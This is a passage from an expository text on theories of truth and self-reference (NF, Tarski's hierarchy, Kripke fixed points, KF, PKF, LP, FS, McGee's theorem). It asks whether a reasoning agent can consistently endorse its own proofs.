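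Writing x ∈ y for "x is a member of y", we call a condition stratified if we can give each variable a whole number so that

- wherever x = y occurs, x and y have the same number;
- wherever x ∈ y occurs, y has a number exactly one higher than x.

| Condition | Can we number it? | Consequence in NF |
|---|---|---|
| x ∉ x | No, x would need two numbers | No axiom provides Russell's set |
| x ∈ x | No, for the same reason | No axiom provides a set of all self-members |
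| x = x | Yes, give x the number 0 | There is a set V of everything |

Negation makes no difference to the test, so x ∈ x fails it, as x ∉ x does. NF cannot have a set of all self-members, because every set in NF has a complement, and the complement of this one would be Russell's set.

Everything is identical to itself, so everything belongs to V, including V itself. V ∈ V is therefore a theorem of NF, although type theory forbids formulas of that form. Quine's numbers apply only to the variables in a definition, so in NF, as Wilshaw emphasises, we can ask whether any set is a member of any other. Stratification restricts which conditions define sets but does not rule out self-membership. NF also accepts other very large collections, including the set of all groups and the set of all ordinals (Forster 2025, *Quine's Set Theory NF*).

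An agent can apply stratification to its standards if we read x ∈ y as "x meets the standard y". Suppose the robot endorses every standard that at least one thing meets. The condition is ∃y (y ∈ x), where ∃ means "there is". It is stratified, since we can assign 0 to y and 1 to x, so it defines a standard e. The dotted block meets the standard of being a block, so that standard meets e. Because something meets e, e meets itself, and the robot endorses its own criterion. If s is another defined standard, such as "never requires two conflicting signals to be green", the robot can also write "every standard I endorse meets s", which covers e too.

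Comprehension still doesn't give the robot a standard of being a self-endorsing standard, because the condition x ∈ x isn't stratified. Induction is restricted too. Forster explains that a number in NF is whatever belongs to every set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1. To prove by induction that all numbers have some property, we need the set of things that have it, and the axioms guarantee this set only if the condition is stratified. So even if the robot proves that the first standard in a series meets itself and that, whenever one does, so does the next, it can't conclude by induction that they all do.

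Stratification helps the robot even less with sentences. NF contains arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem limit it just as they limit Peano arithmetic.

### The consistency of New Foundations

For decades nobody knew whether NF was consistent. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that NF refutes the axiom of choice, the principle that we can always pick one member from each set in a collection of non-empty sets. Much of mathematics uses this axiom, so the result cast doubt on NF. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved that NFU, a version that allows many different objects with no members, is consistent. NFU is also compatible with the axiom of choice.

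Holmes has claimed a proof for NF itself since 2010. It uses *tangled type theory*, which Holmes introduced in 1995. A set in this theory can have members of every lower type, and its members of any single lower type are enough to determine it. The argument from tangled types to NF runs as follows:

1. Specker showed in 1962 that NF is consistent if simple type theory remains consistent with certain extra axioms. For each sentence, there is an axiom stating that the sentence holds exactly when its copy one type higher does.
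2. A contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms. Suppose that the sentences in them mention n types. Any n types of tangled type theory, taken in ascending order, can play the part of those n types, and each choice makes some of the sentences true and others false.
3. There are only finitely many such patterns. By Ramsey's theorem, there is therefore an infinite set of types from which every choice of n types gives the same pattern.
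4. Relabel the types in that set as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence now agrees with its copy one type higher, so the finitely many axioms are consistent.

The hard part is showing that tangled type theory has a model. Holmes and Wilshaw describe the proofs as "difficult to read, insanely involved". In April 2024 Wilshaw finished checking in Lean that the model exists. By March 2026 nobody had put the four steps above into Lean, but they are routine variants of Jensen's argument, and NF is now known to be consistent. Wilshaw warns that Lean cannot check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by it, so a person has to check the statement of the theorem. Holmes reports in *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page* that he has done this. The construction can be carried out in ZFC, so our assurance about NF, too, comes from a stronger theory.

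An agent's standards don't depend on this result. Extensionality is the wrong principle for properties, since different properties can apply to exactly the same things. Stratified comprehension without extensionality is part of NFU, so Jensen's proof already covers it. Holmes likewise thinks NFU addresses the philosophical issues just as well as NF does.

### Not knowing which level to use

Kripke objected that speakers often cannot know which level their own statements need. When Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, "false" must have a higher level than everything Nixon has said on the subject. Jones may not know what Nixon said, or how many of those remarks were about truth. If Jones picks too low a level, the statement does not cover some of Nixon's assertions.

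Picking a very high level doesn't help when two people talk about each other. In another of Kripke's examples, Nixon's counsel John Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's statement, so each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet the facts can settle both. If Dean has made one true statement about the break-in, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true. Two agents that review each other's logs could easily be in the same position. Kripke's own theory instead uses a single truth predicate and leaves some sentences without a truth value.

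In this hierarchy, a reflective agent also cannot say "everything I endorse, at any level, is true", because T₁, T₂ and T₃ are separate symbols and the agent cannot replace their subscripts with a variable. The designer could add a predicate T_ω that covers all the finite levels, but it would not cover sentences that contain T_ω, because those are not at any finite level.

The designer could also make the level an argument of the predicate, with T(n, x) meaning "x is true at level n". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence M equivalent to "M is not true at any level". If M were true at some level, then M would hold, so M would not be true at any level, which is a contradiction. So M is not true at any level, which is equivalent to M. The agent has proved a sentence that is not true at any level according to its own theory of truth. The rule that predicates apply only to lower levels is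 also about all levels, so the agent follows a rule that it cannot state at any one level.

Defenders of levels reply that Tarski was designing languages for science, where the designer decides what speakers can say. An agent's designer is in the same position, and a program with the whole log can compute the level a statement needs, which Jones could not do. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that context determines the level even in everyday speech, so speakers don't have to know it. The agent can write the general claim without subscripts and assert it at every level at once, much as Russell did with types.

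Computing the level works for a finished log, but not for outputs that the agent has yet to produce or for agents that each want to cover everything the other says. Asserting the claim at every level at once raises a difficulty that Holmes describes for the axiom of infinity in simple type theory. When written without type subscripts, the axiom contains no variable from which a reader could work out the types. It has to hold for every type, but the language cannot quantify over types. Similarly, the agent can assert each instance of its claim but cannot state the whole claim in a single sentence, so it fails the checklist's first demand.

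### Levels and stratification on the checklist

The table scores Tarski's hierarchy combined with the tower of theories, and stratified properties in NFU with an axiom of infinity.

| Demand | Levels | Stratified properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | One per level, none for all levels | Yes for standards, no for sentences |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | No | No, though a standard can cover itself |
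| 3. No contradiction | Met | Met |
| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | Met, if the ordinals are genuine | Met, since some models have only ordinary numbers |
| 5. Weaver's four situations | Resolved only for lower theories | Not resolved |
| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical logic, with levels to track | Classical logic, with restricted induction |

On the fifth demand, suppose that the railway machine reasons in S₁ and its assistant in S₀. The machine can act on the assistant's report, on a proof in S₀ that is too long to write out, and on the damaged record if the proof it mentions is in S₀. It can also prove that S₀ is consistent. All four difficulties return when the proofs are in S₁. They may never arise on a railway with one supervising machine and any number of weaker assistants, but they will arise if two machines of equal strength have to rely on each other's unseen proofs.

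## Letting some self-applications have no truth value, or two

Two machines that review each other's logs cannot each be at a higher level than the other. Kripke avoids this problem by using a single truth predicate, T, which applies to every sentence of the language. The facts determine which sentences get a truth value, and the rest, including the liar sentence, have none.

### Building up truth in rounds

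Kripke imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who doesn't yet understand it. The learner is told only that they may assert or deny that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert or deny the sentence itself. The learner knows that snow is white, so they can assert that "Snow is white" is true. If that sentence appeared in yesterday's newspaper, they can also assert "Some sentence in yesterday's newspaper is true", and then assert that this second sentence is true.

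Written as a procedure, the construction has four steps:

1. Start with T undefined for every sentence.
2. Evaluate every sentence using the facts and the current T. If they don't settle a sentence, leave it undefined.
3. Make T true of the sentences that came out true, and false of those that came out false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 2 needs rules for compound sentences with undefined parts. Kripke mainly uses Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued tables, where U stands for "undefined" and A → B means ¬A ∨ B.

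| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | True | False |
| True | U | False | U | True | U |
| False | True | True | False | True | True |
| False | False | True | False | False | True |
| False | U | True | False | U | True |
| U | True | U | U | True | True |
| U | False | U | False | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U | U |

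A compound sentence gets a truth value as soon as its parts determine one, so a disjunction with one true part is true regardless of the other part. "Every" works like a long conjunction and "some" like a long disjunction.

Replacing a U with "true" or "false" never changes a value the tables have already given. Later rounds can therefore add values but can't remove or reverse any. Since the language has a fixed number of sentences, the additions must eventually stop. At that point, for every sentence A, T⌜A⌝ and A either have the same value or both have none. Kripke calls this a fixed point because another round would change nothing.

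The process may need infinitely many rounds. In the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on, each sentence gets its value one round after the previous one. "Everything in this series is true" can get its value only after all of them, so Kripke combines the results of the finite rounds and continues from there. For the language of arithmetic, the process stops only at the first ordinal that no program can describe, so no computer could finish it, though a short log is much easier to evaluate.

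### Running the procedure on the log

The robot's first two outputs, about the dotted and striped blocks, don't mention truth, so they get their values in the first round. T is undefined in that round, so the third output is too. In the second round, "At least one of my outputs is false" becomes a disjunction with one part for each output, and "All my outputs are true" becomes a conjunction. "False" here means "has a true negation".

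| Output 3 | Outputs 1 and 2 | Output 3 in the second round | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of my outputs is false" | Both true | False ∨ false ∨ U | None |
| "At least one of my outputs is false" | Output 2 false | False ∨ true ∨ U | True |
| "All my outputs are true" | Both true | True ∧ true ∧ U | None |
| "All my outputs are true" | Output 2 false | True ∧ false ∧ U | False |

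When both block reports are true, every round after the second gives the same results as the second, so output 3 never gets a truth value. The harmless disclaimer comes out true, and no one has to assign it a level.

The same procedure handles machines that review each other. Suppose machine A outputs "Everything machine B outputs is false", machine B outputs "Everything machine A outputs is false", and A has also correctly reported a green signal. B's claim becomes false in the second round because A's report is true. If all of B's other outputs are false too, A's claim becomes true in the third round.

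### What happens to a sentence that endorses itself

Starting with T undefined everywhere leads to the *least* fixed point, whose values hold in every other fixed point too. Other starting points can give more sentences a truth value. Suppose that both block reports are true, and we begin by declaring "All my outputs are true" true. Each round then evaluates it as true ∧ true ∧ true, so it stays true. If we begin by declaring it false, it stays false. The disclaimer has no truth value in any fixed point, because a fixed point that made it true would also have to make it false, and vice versa. Kripke calls a sentence with no truth value in any fixed point paradoxical.

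Some sentences that have no value in the least fixed point can take only one value in other fixed points. Kripke's example is "Either this sentence or its negation is true", which is true in some fixed points and false in none. He singles out the largest fixed point that never conflicts with another, because it assigns values without making arbitrary choices. A sentence that merely endorses itself has no value in that fixed point either.

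The value of the general self-trust claim, ∀x (E(x) → T(x)), in the least fixed point depends on which sentences E applies to. Suppose E picks out a definite collection of sentences. If any of them is false, the claim is false. If all of them are true and the claim isn't among them, the claim is true, as with "Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true." If the claim is among them and all the others are true, it never gets a value, because its own value would have to be settled first. The procedure can therefore refute an agent's trust in itself but never confirm it.

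A designer could choose a fixed point that makes the claim true, but the facts would support the opposite choice equally well. An agent that reasons classically doesn't have even this option, because it endorses L ∨ ¬L, where L is the liar. That disjunction has no value in any fixed point, so the claim isn't true in any. The problem remains if E has gaps of its own. If E is T, for example, the claim becomes "Everything true is true", which has no value because its instance for the liar has none.

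Kripke also considers Bas van Fraassen's *supervaluations*, which make a sentence true if it comes out true however we fill in the gaps. L ∨ ¬L is then true, although neither L nor ¬L is. An agent can also truly state that every theorem of pure logic is true. But a self-trust claim that covers itself still has no truth value, since we can fill its gap with either true or false.

### The Kripke–Feferman theory

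Kripke describes fixed points from outside, in ordinary set theory. An agent that is to reason with T needs axioms, and Solomon Feferman supplied them in the theory now called KF. It consists of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas containing T, and thirteen axioms for truth. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy amounts to this table:

| Sentence | It is true exactly when | Its negation is true exactly when |
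|---|---|---|
| An equation | it is correct | it is incorrect |
| ¬A | (see the row for A) | A is true |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true | ¬A or ¬B is true |
| A ∨ B | A or B is true | ¬A and ¬B are both true |
| ∀x A(x) | every instance is true | some instance has a true negation |
| ∃x A(x) | some instance is true | every instance has a true negation |
| T⌜A⌝ | A is true | ¬A is true |

The table has no axiom that ¬A is true whenever A is not, which leaves room for gaps.

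A theory's proof-theoretic strength measures how much it can prove, above all about numbers. Logicians determine it by matching the theory with another whose strength they already know. Feferman showed that KF is as strong as Tarski's hierarchy continued through every level below the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on. KF thus achieves with one truth predicate what the hierarchy achieves with infinitely many. Feferman wanted a single theory, rather than a sequence of them, that would make explicit what someone who accepts Peano arithmetic has implicitly accepted.

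But KF reasons in classical logic about a predicate that doesn't obey classical logic. Many versions add an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, and the theory then proves the liar:

1. T⌜L⌝ ↔ T⌜¬L⌝. Since L is equivalent to ¬T⌜L⌝, it is true exactly when ¬T⌜L⌝ is, and by the last row of the table that is exactly when ¬L is true.
2. L and ¬L are not both true, by the added axiom.
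3. ¬T⌜L⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. L, from line 3.

The theory proves at line 3 that L is not true, and at line 4 it proves L. *In defence of PKF* (Rumfitt 2023) cites Vann McGee's objection that a proof is pointless if it gives us no grounds for believing its conclusion. Tim Maudlin replies that asserting an untrue sentence may sometimes be permissible. Rumfitt finds this hard to reconcile with the common view that to assert a sentence is to present it as true.

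If E is provability in this theory, a reflective agent can prove both E⌜L⌝ and ¬T⌜L⌝, so it refutes its own self-trust claim. Dropping the added axiom avoids the refutation, but the agent still can't safely add the self-trust claim. L ∨ ¬L is a theorem of classical logic, so the claim would imply that it is true. Then either L or ¬L would be true, and by line 1 so would the other. This is why KF fails Zicchetti's test for contradictions inside the truth predicate.

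### Reasoning with gaps throughout

Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed the mismatch in 2006 with PKF ("partial KF"), which uses Kleene's logic for all its reasoning. Its truth principles are inference rules, and an inference is correct only if true premises guarantee a true conclusion and a false conclusion guarantees at least one false premise. The agent can infer T⌜A⌝ from A, and A from T⌜A⌝.

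In PKF, L and ¬L each follow from the other. That would be a contradiction in classical logic, but in PKF it only means that L has no truth value. An agent that derives ¬L from L cannot conclude ¬L outright, because L might be neither true nor false.

Rumfitt defends this as an account of P. F. Strawson's idea that a true sentence describes things as they are. The liar doesn't describe how things are, and neither does any sentence that only calls it true or untrue. "Snow is black and the liar is true" is still false, because its first half is false.

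An agent whose logic lets some sentences have no truth value, or two, can no longer always conclude A → B after assuming A and deriving B. Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in such a logic. PKF also proves less about numbers than KF. Halbach could establish transfinite induction in PKF only for ordinals below ω^ω, while the usual proof in KF reaches every ordinal below ε₀. So an agent that changes its logic only for sentences about truth can lose theorems that don't mention truth. Logicians still dispute how much of this loss is due to the logic and how much to PKF's particular axioms.

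Gaps also don't avoid Gödel's second theorem. Suppose the agent adds the self-trust claim to PKF and lets E be provability in the enlarged theory. The instance for 0 = 1 is ¬Prov⌜0 = 1⌝ ∨ T⌜0 = 1⌝. The second disjunct is false, so the agent can prove the first, which states its own consistency. Classical logic still applies to this arithmetical statement, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is inconsistent.

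### Both true and false

Priest's view that the liar sentence L is both true and false requires a *paraconsistent* logic, one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The simplest one, LP, has the same truth tables as Kleene's logic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that its third value means "both" instead of "undefined". An agent may assert a sentence that is both, since it is at least true. The agent may therefore assert L, ¬L and L ∨ ¬L, but not 0 = 1, which is only false.

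Curry's sentence C is equivalent to T⌜C⌝ → A. Let A be "the new signalling program is safe", and suppose A is only false. If C is both true and false, so is T⌜C⌝, and the table for "both → false" gives "both", so the assignment is stable. The agent may then assert T⌜C⌝ and T⌜C⌝ → A, but not A, so modus ponens fails. If the third value instead means "undefined", Curry's argument stops earlier, because the conditional T⌜C⌝ → C has no value and the agent cannot assert it.

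A designer could add another conditional that keeps modus ponens, but it would have to give up contraction, the other rule that Curry's argument relies on. Hartry Field has proposed such a conditional for the approach with gaps.

In LP, the general self-trust claim does get a truth value. Suppose the agent endorses the liar sentence L and nothing that is simply false. Then the claim's instance for L is both true and false, and so is the whole claim. The agent may therefore assert both "Everything I endorse is true" and "Something I endorse is not true". It also can't safely use the claim to infer T⌜A⌝ from E⌜A⌝, because that step takes modus ponens, which is invalid in LP.

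### The agent cannot report the gap

In Kripke's least fixed point, the liar is not true, because no round ever makes it true. But the agent cannot state this. T⌜L⌝ has no value, so ¬T⌜L⌝ has none either, and the language contains no predicate for "has no value". If it did, the agent could form the sentence "This sentence is false or has no value":

- If the sentence is true, then it is false or has no value.
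- If it is false, then one of its alternatives holds, so it is true.
- If it has no value, then its other alternative holds, so it is true.

Philosophers call this a revenge problem, since the status introduced to handle the liar sentence produces a new liar sentence. We need a richer language to state that the original liar has no truth value, so Kripke acknowledges that his approach still needs something like Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

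Kripke describes one way to express the missing statement in the language, which is to reach a fixed point and then make T false of every sentence that isn't true there. The agent can now say ¬T⌜L⌝, and classical logic holds again. But ¬T⌜L⌝ is equivalent to L, so L is now true in the ordinary sense although T doesn't apply to it. T still describes truth before the change, so truth after the change needs another predicate. Rumfitt accepts that "true" has these two senses, but doubts that any known set of axioms captures the later one satisfactorily.

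LP has a similar difficulty with exclusion. Asserting ¬A doesn't rule out A, so an agent that calls a program "not unsafe" hasn't denied that it is unsafe.

### Asserted, denied or undetermined

A practical system can use a label outside its language to mark claims that it neither asserts nor denies. In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes that AI systems in high-stakes domains label claims Asserted, Denied or Undetermined. The first two labels require a certificate that outsiders can inspect and contest. Without one, the system must return Undetermined and give a reason.

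In Jülich's example, users ask a chatbot whether a minister behaved corruptly. The chatbot calculates lower and upper bounds on a score for the evidence, and may assert the charge only if the lower bound is at least 0.7. Early press reports give bounds of 0.42 and 0.81, so the answer is Undetermined. After a congressional report, the bounds are 0.76 and 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the charge. If the evidence had exonerated the minister, with bounds of 0.12 and 0.29, the chatbot could have denied the charge.

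With the evidence fixed, tighter bounds can settle an open question but never reverse an answer, much like Kripke's rounds, though new evidence can reverse one. The labels also concern only what the system is entitled to say, so the chatbot has to return Undetermined even though the minister either was or wasn't corrupt.

Jülich argues that the third label is unavoidable. A system that always answered Asserted or Denied, with sound certificates, would contain a procedure for deciding every question in its scope, and no such procedure exists for arithmetic.

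A system with sound certificates cannot assert the sentence "This system will not label this sentence Asserted," because asserting it would make it false. It cannot deny the sentence either, because a sound denial would require that the system assert it. The system therefore labels the sentence Undetermined, which makes it true. The label describes the system's position without contradiction because the label is not a sentence the system has to certify.

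The scheme depends on the certificates, and Jülich concedes that strict numerical bounds become uninformative for very large language models. The chatbot's bounds are idealised, and real systems would need statistical substitutes. A vendor could also evade hard questions by narrowing the system's scope or cutting the time allowed for finding certificates, so Jülich wants outsiders to audit those settings. Even a perfect certificate for one answer wouldn't show that the checker is sound in general. The system would need a certificate for the checker itself if it were asked whether everything it asserts is true.

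### Gaps and gluts on the checklist

| Demand | Gaps throughout (PKF) | Classical KF | Both true and false (LP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | No, by Gödel's theorem | No, and refutable with the added axiom | Assertible, but so is its negation |
| 3. No contradiction | Met | Fails inside T once the agent adds the claim | Fails by design |
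| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | Met | Met | Met if only sentences about truth can be both |
| 5. Weaver's four situations | Resolved only for weaker theories | Resolved only for weaker theories | Not resolved without modus ponens |
| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical only for sentences without T, with some arithmetic lost | Classical, but some theorems are untrue | Modus ponens is unreliable |

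## Keeping classical logic and restricting the rules for truth

An agent that reasons in PKF or LP gives up classical logic for sentences about truth. In KF it keeps classical logic, but may have to assert sentences that it also declares untrue. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard found another option in 1987. In their theory, FS, classical logic applies both outside and inside the truth predicate, so for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true. FS avoids the liar paradox by letting the agent infer T⌜A⌝ from A, or A from T⌜A⌝, only when it has already proved the premise.

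### Six axioms and two rules

FS contains Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas containing T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six axioms for truth, which apply to all sentences, including those that contain T.

| Sentence | It is true exactly when |
|---|---|
| An equation | it is correct |
| ¬A | A is not true |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true |
| A ∨ B | A or B is true |
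| ∀x A(x) | every instance is true |
| ∃x A(x) | some instance is true |

The two rules are necessitation and its converse, applied to T instead of E.

Under the negation axiom, a designer cannot strengthen just one of these rules to an implication. Suppose release, T⌜A⌝ → A, holds for every sentence. Its instance for ¬A is T⌜¬A⌝ → ¬A, which the negation axiom turns into ¬T⌜A⌝ → ¬A. This is equivalent to capture, A → T⌜A⌝, and release and capture together produce the liar paradox. A similar argument derives release from capture.

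The restriction matters only for sentences that mention truth. For sentences without T, FS proves T⌜A⌝ ↔ A, because its axioms reduce the truth of A to the truth of equations. With a similar axiom for sentences about blocks, the robot can infer "The dotted block is on the black one" from the statement that this sentence is true, and vice versa.

### Where the liar argument stops

The liar derivation used release to get from T⌜L⌝ to L under an assumption, and FS doesn't permit that step. An agent that assumes L can infer ¬T⌜L⌝, but it can't apply necessitation to L, because it hasn't proved L. It can prove the following:

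1. L ↔ ¬T⌜L⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. T⌜L⌝ ↔ T⌜¬T⌜L⌝⌝, from line 1 by necessitation and the axioms.
3. T⌜L⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜T⌜L⌝⌝, from line 2 by the negation axiom.

So exactly one of L and "L is true" is true. This is strange but not contradictory, because FS lacks KF's axiom that T⌜A⌝ is true exactly when A is. Adding that axiom would make FS inconsistent.

FS proves neither L nor ¬L. A proof of L would give T⌜L⌝ by necessitation, but ¬T⌜L⌝ by line 1. A proof of ¬L would give T⌜L⌝ by line 1, and then L by the converse rule. Like Smullyan's visitor to the island, the agent can prove that either L or ¬L is true but never finds out which.

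### Revising a guess about what is true

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), treat truth as a concept with a circular definition. "A is true" means A, but A may itself mention truth. Such a definition can't tell us outright which sentences are true, but it does tell us how to revise a guess:

1. Guess which sentences are true. Any guess will do.
2. Evaluate every sentence classically, using the facts and taking T to apply to the sentences in the guess.
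3. Make the sentences that came out true the new guess, and return to step 2.

Kripke's rounds only add truth values, whereas a round of revision can reverse values from the previous round. The table shows the results of revision on the robot's log, with "false" meaning "not true". Both block reports are correct in every row except the fourth.

| Output | Initial guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
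|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block report | Any | True | True | True | True |
| "At least one of my outputs is false" | Nothing is true | True | False | True | False |
| "At least one of my outputs is false" | Everything is true | False | True | False | True |
| "At least one of my outputs is false", with output 2 wrong | Everything is true | False | True | True | True |
| "All my outputs are true" | Nothing is true | False | False | False | False |
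| "All my outputs are true" | Everything is true | True | True | True | True |

The block reports settle at once. When both reports are correct, the disclaimer alternates forever. If the current guess includes the disclaimer, all three outputs count as true, so the disclaimer comes out false. In the next round, its falsehood makes it true again. When output 2 is wrong, the disclaimer soon settles on true, whatever the initial guess.

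"All my outputs are true" also settles, but its final value depends on the initial guess. Gupta and Belnap count a sentence as true only if it settles on true from every initial guess, so the truth of the other outputs isn't enough to establish this one. As in Kripke's construction, a general self-trust claim that covers itself is not established, although L ∨ ¬L is now true in every round.

### Why FS is consistent

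Revision also shows that FS is consistent. From round 1 on, the guess is the set of sentences that came out true in a classical evaluation, so the six axioms hold. If A holds in every round from the nth on, then A is in every guess made from that point, so T⌜A⌝ holds from the next round on. Conversely, if T⌜A⌝ holds in every round from some point on, then so does A.

A proof uses the two rules only finitely many times, so every theorem of FS holds in all sufficiently late rounds. No round makes 0 = 1 true, so FS doesn't prove it. Every round uses the ordinary natural numbers, so any theorem of FS that is purely arithmetical is true.

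### McGee's theorem

Each theorem holds from some round on, but there may be no single round in which all the theorems hold. Vann McGee showed in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) that theories like FS are ω-inconsistent. The proof below follows the version in Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017).

Every sentence A begins an endless series of sentences. Step 0 is A, step 1 is "A is true", and each later step states that the one before it is true. The agent can compute the code number of step n in arithmetic, so it can make claims about all the steps at once. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "some step in the series for G is not true". Let W be the opposite claim, that every step in the series for G is true.

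1. G ↔ ¬W, by the diagonal lemma.
2. W → T⌜G⌝, because G is step 0.
3. W → T⌜W⌝. If every step is true, then for each n, "step n is true" is true, because it is step n + 1. These sentences are the instances of W, so W is true by the axiom for ∀.
4. T⌜G⌝ → ¬T⌜W⌝, from line 1 by necessitation and the axioms.
5. ¬W, because by lines 2 to 4, W would imply both T⌜W⌝ and ¬T⌜W⌝.
6. G, from lines 1 and 5.
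7. T⌜G⌝, T⌜T⌜G⌝⌝, T⌜T⌜T⌜G⌝⌝⌝ and so on, from line 6 by repeated necessitation.

By line 7, the agent can prove that step 0 is true, that step 1 is true, and so on for any step we name. By line 5, it has also proved that some step is not true.

The rounds of revision show how this can happen without a contradiction. If we start from the guess that nothing is true, the series develops as follows:

| Round | Step 0 (G) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
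|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | True | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | True | True | False |
| 4 | True | True | True | True |

Each step eventually becomes true and stays true, but in every finite round some later steps are still false. Gupta and Belnap continue the procedure beyond all the finite rounds, keeping the values that have settled. Every step is then true, so the next evaluation makes G false. Since FS proves G, it fits only the finite rounds.

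Stern also derives the result from Löb's theorem. A sentence is ω-true if every step in its series is true. The ω-rule leads from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on to ∀x A(x). No real agent can use this rule, because it has infinitely many premises, but if one could, ω-truth would satisfy the three derivability conditions and Löb's theorem would apply. Since FS proves that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, FS with the ω-rule would then prove 0 = 1. McGee's theorem is in this sense related to Gödel's second theorem.

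Self-reference isn't essential either. Leitgeb notes that similar results follow from a variant of Yablo's infinite sequence of sentences, in which each sentence states that not all the later ones are true.

### The agent refutes its own self-trust claim

The same conflict arises when an agent that reasons in FS considers its own proofs. We can ignore the converse rule, since the proof of McGee's theorem doesn't use it. For any fixed number k, FS proves that everything provable with at most k nested uses of necessitation is true. When k is 0, the agent shows that all the axioms are true, using necessitation for the six axioms about truth. It then shows by induction on the length of proofs that logical inference preserves truth. Applying necessitation to this result leads to the case where k is 1, and so on.

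Yet the agent can refute the general claim that everything it can prove is true:

1. FS proves that G is provable in FS.
2. FS proves that if a sentence is provable, then so is the statement that it is true.
3. So FS proves, by induction, that every step in the series for G is provable.
4. FS proves that some step is not true.

The agent concludes that something it can prove is not true. But it can't find an example, because for any particular step, it can also prove that the step is true.

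Making E a new symbol moves the conflict to the agent's claims about its own endorsements. In Gorbow's extension of FS, which contains the general claim ∀x (E(x) → T(x)), an agent can prove of each step in the series for G that it endorses that step. But some step is not true, so the general claim leads the agent to the false conclusion that there is a step it does not endorse.

### Is the defect tolerable?

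One defense of FS is that the defect never affects what the agent concludes about numbers, blocks or signals. Any finite set of FS's theorems holds in some round of revision, with ordinary numbers, and a real agent proves only finitely many. A designer who reads the agent's log can therefore take "true" to mean "true in round k", for a large enough k. *Development Processes* (2025) also counts as a virtue that FS proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true.

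*Development Processes* nevertheless regards ω-inconsistency as the theory's main philosophical drawback. To interpret all the theorems of FS together, we would need a failing step whose number is larger than every ordinary number. That step would be a "sentence" with infinitely many nested occurrences of "is true", which no agent can write. If we use a stronger arithmetic that only the ordinary numbers satisfy, such as second-order arithmetic, no interpretation is left. A theory of probability built in the same way has the same defect, which Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) call "almost as bad as full inconsistency" in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*.

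The defence works for an agent that only reports individual results, but it doesn't extend to the self-trust claim. A k large enough to interpret one log may be too small for the next, so "everything I will ever endorse is true" has no fixed reading. The agent could instead assert that everything it proves with at most a million nested uses of necessitation is true. But proving that statement takes more than a million nested uses, so it doesn't cover its own proof.

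### What each theory of truth gives up

Leitgeb's eight desiderata show what a designer would lose by choosing a different theory. Here they are with the theories that give them up.

| Desideratum | Theory that gives it up |
|---|---|
| Truth is a predicate, and a theory of syntax is available | None of those below |
| Mathematical and empirical theories are provably true | None of those below |
| The truth predicate has no types | Tarski's hierarchy |
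| T⌜A⌝ ↔ A holds for every sentence | KF, FS, supervaluations |
| The truth of a compound depends only on the truth of its parts | Supervaluations |
| The theory allows the standard interpretation | FS |
| The same logic holds inside and outside T | KF |
| The logic outside T is classical | Field's theory |

Without types, the liar paradox forces a choice between classical logic and the naive principle T⌜A⌝ ↔ A. Field keeps the naive principle by using a new conditional, though Leitgeb leaves open whether truth is then fully compositional. If we keep classical logic, McGee's theorem implies that we can have at most two of compositional truth, the standard interpretation, and the same logic inside and outside T. KF, FS and the supervaluation theory each give up a different one.

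None of these three classical theories suits an agent that wants to vouch for its own proofs. In the supervaluation theory and in KF with the consistency axiom, the agent can prove both L and ¬T⌜L⌝, so L is a specific counterexample to the self-trust claim. In FS, the agent knows only that a counterexample exists.

Leitgeb doesn't rank the desiderata. For a self-trusting agent, the counterexample in KF and the supervaluation theory seems easier to tolerate than the one in FS, because a designer can at least recognize the first as a sentence about truth and decide whether to make an exception for it.

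### Avoiding ω-inconsistency

McGee's proof relies on line 3, which infers that a generalisation is true from the truth of all its instances. Cieśliński and colleagues show that FS becomes ω-consistent if we drop the axioms for "every" and "some" and keep T⌜A⌝ ↔ A for sentences without T. To build an interpretation that keeps the ordinary numbers, they run the rounds of revision, collect the sentences that settle on true, and extend this collection until it contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation.

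In this interpretation, everything the weakened theory proves is true. An agent can therefore consistently add this claim as an axiom, as long as it doesn't apply necessitation to the axiom. But the axiom covers only the original theory, not the extended one. The weakened theory also proves no new arithmetic, whereas FS is as strong as all the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy together. The agent can also no longer conclude that a general rule is true after showing that each of its instances is true.

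*Visibility Theory* (2026) blocks McGee's proof at the same step, using a predicate of "visibility" in place of truth. The theory is ω-consistent, but in exchange one of its own axioms no longer holds inside that predicate.

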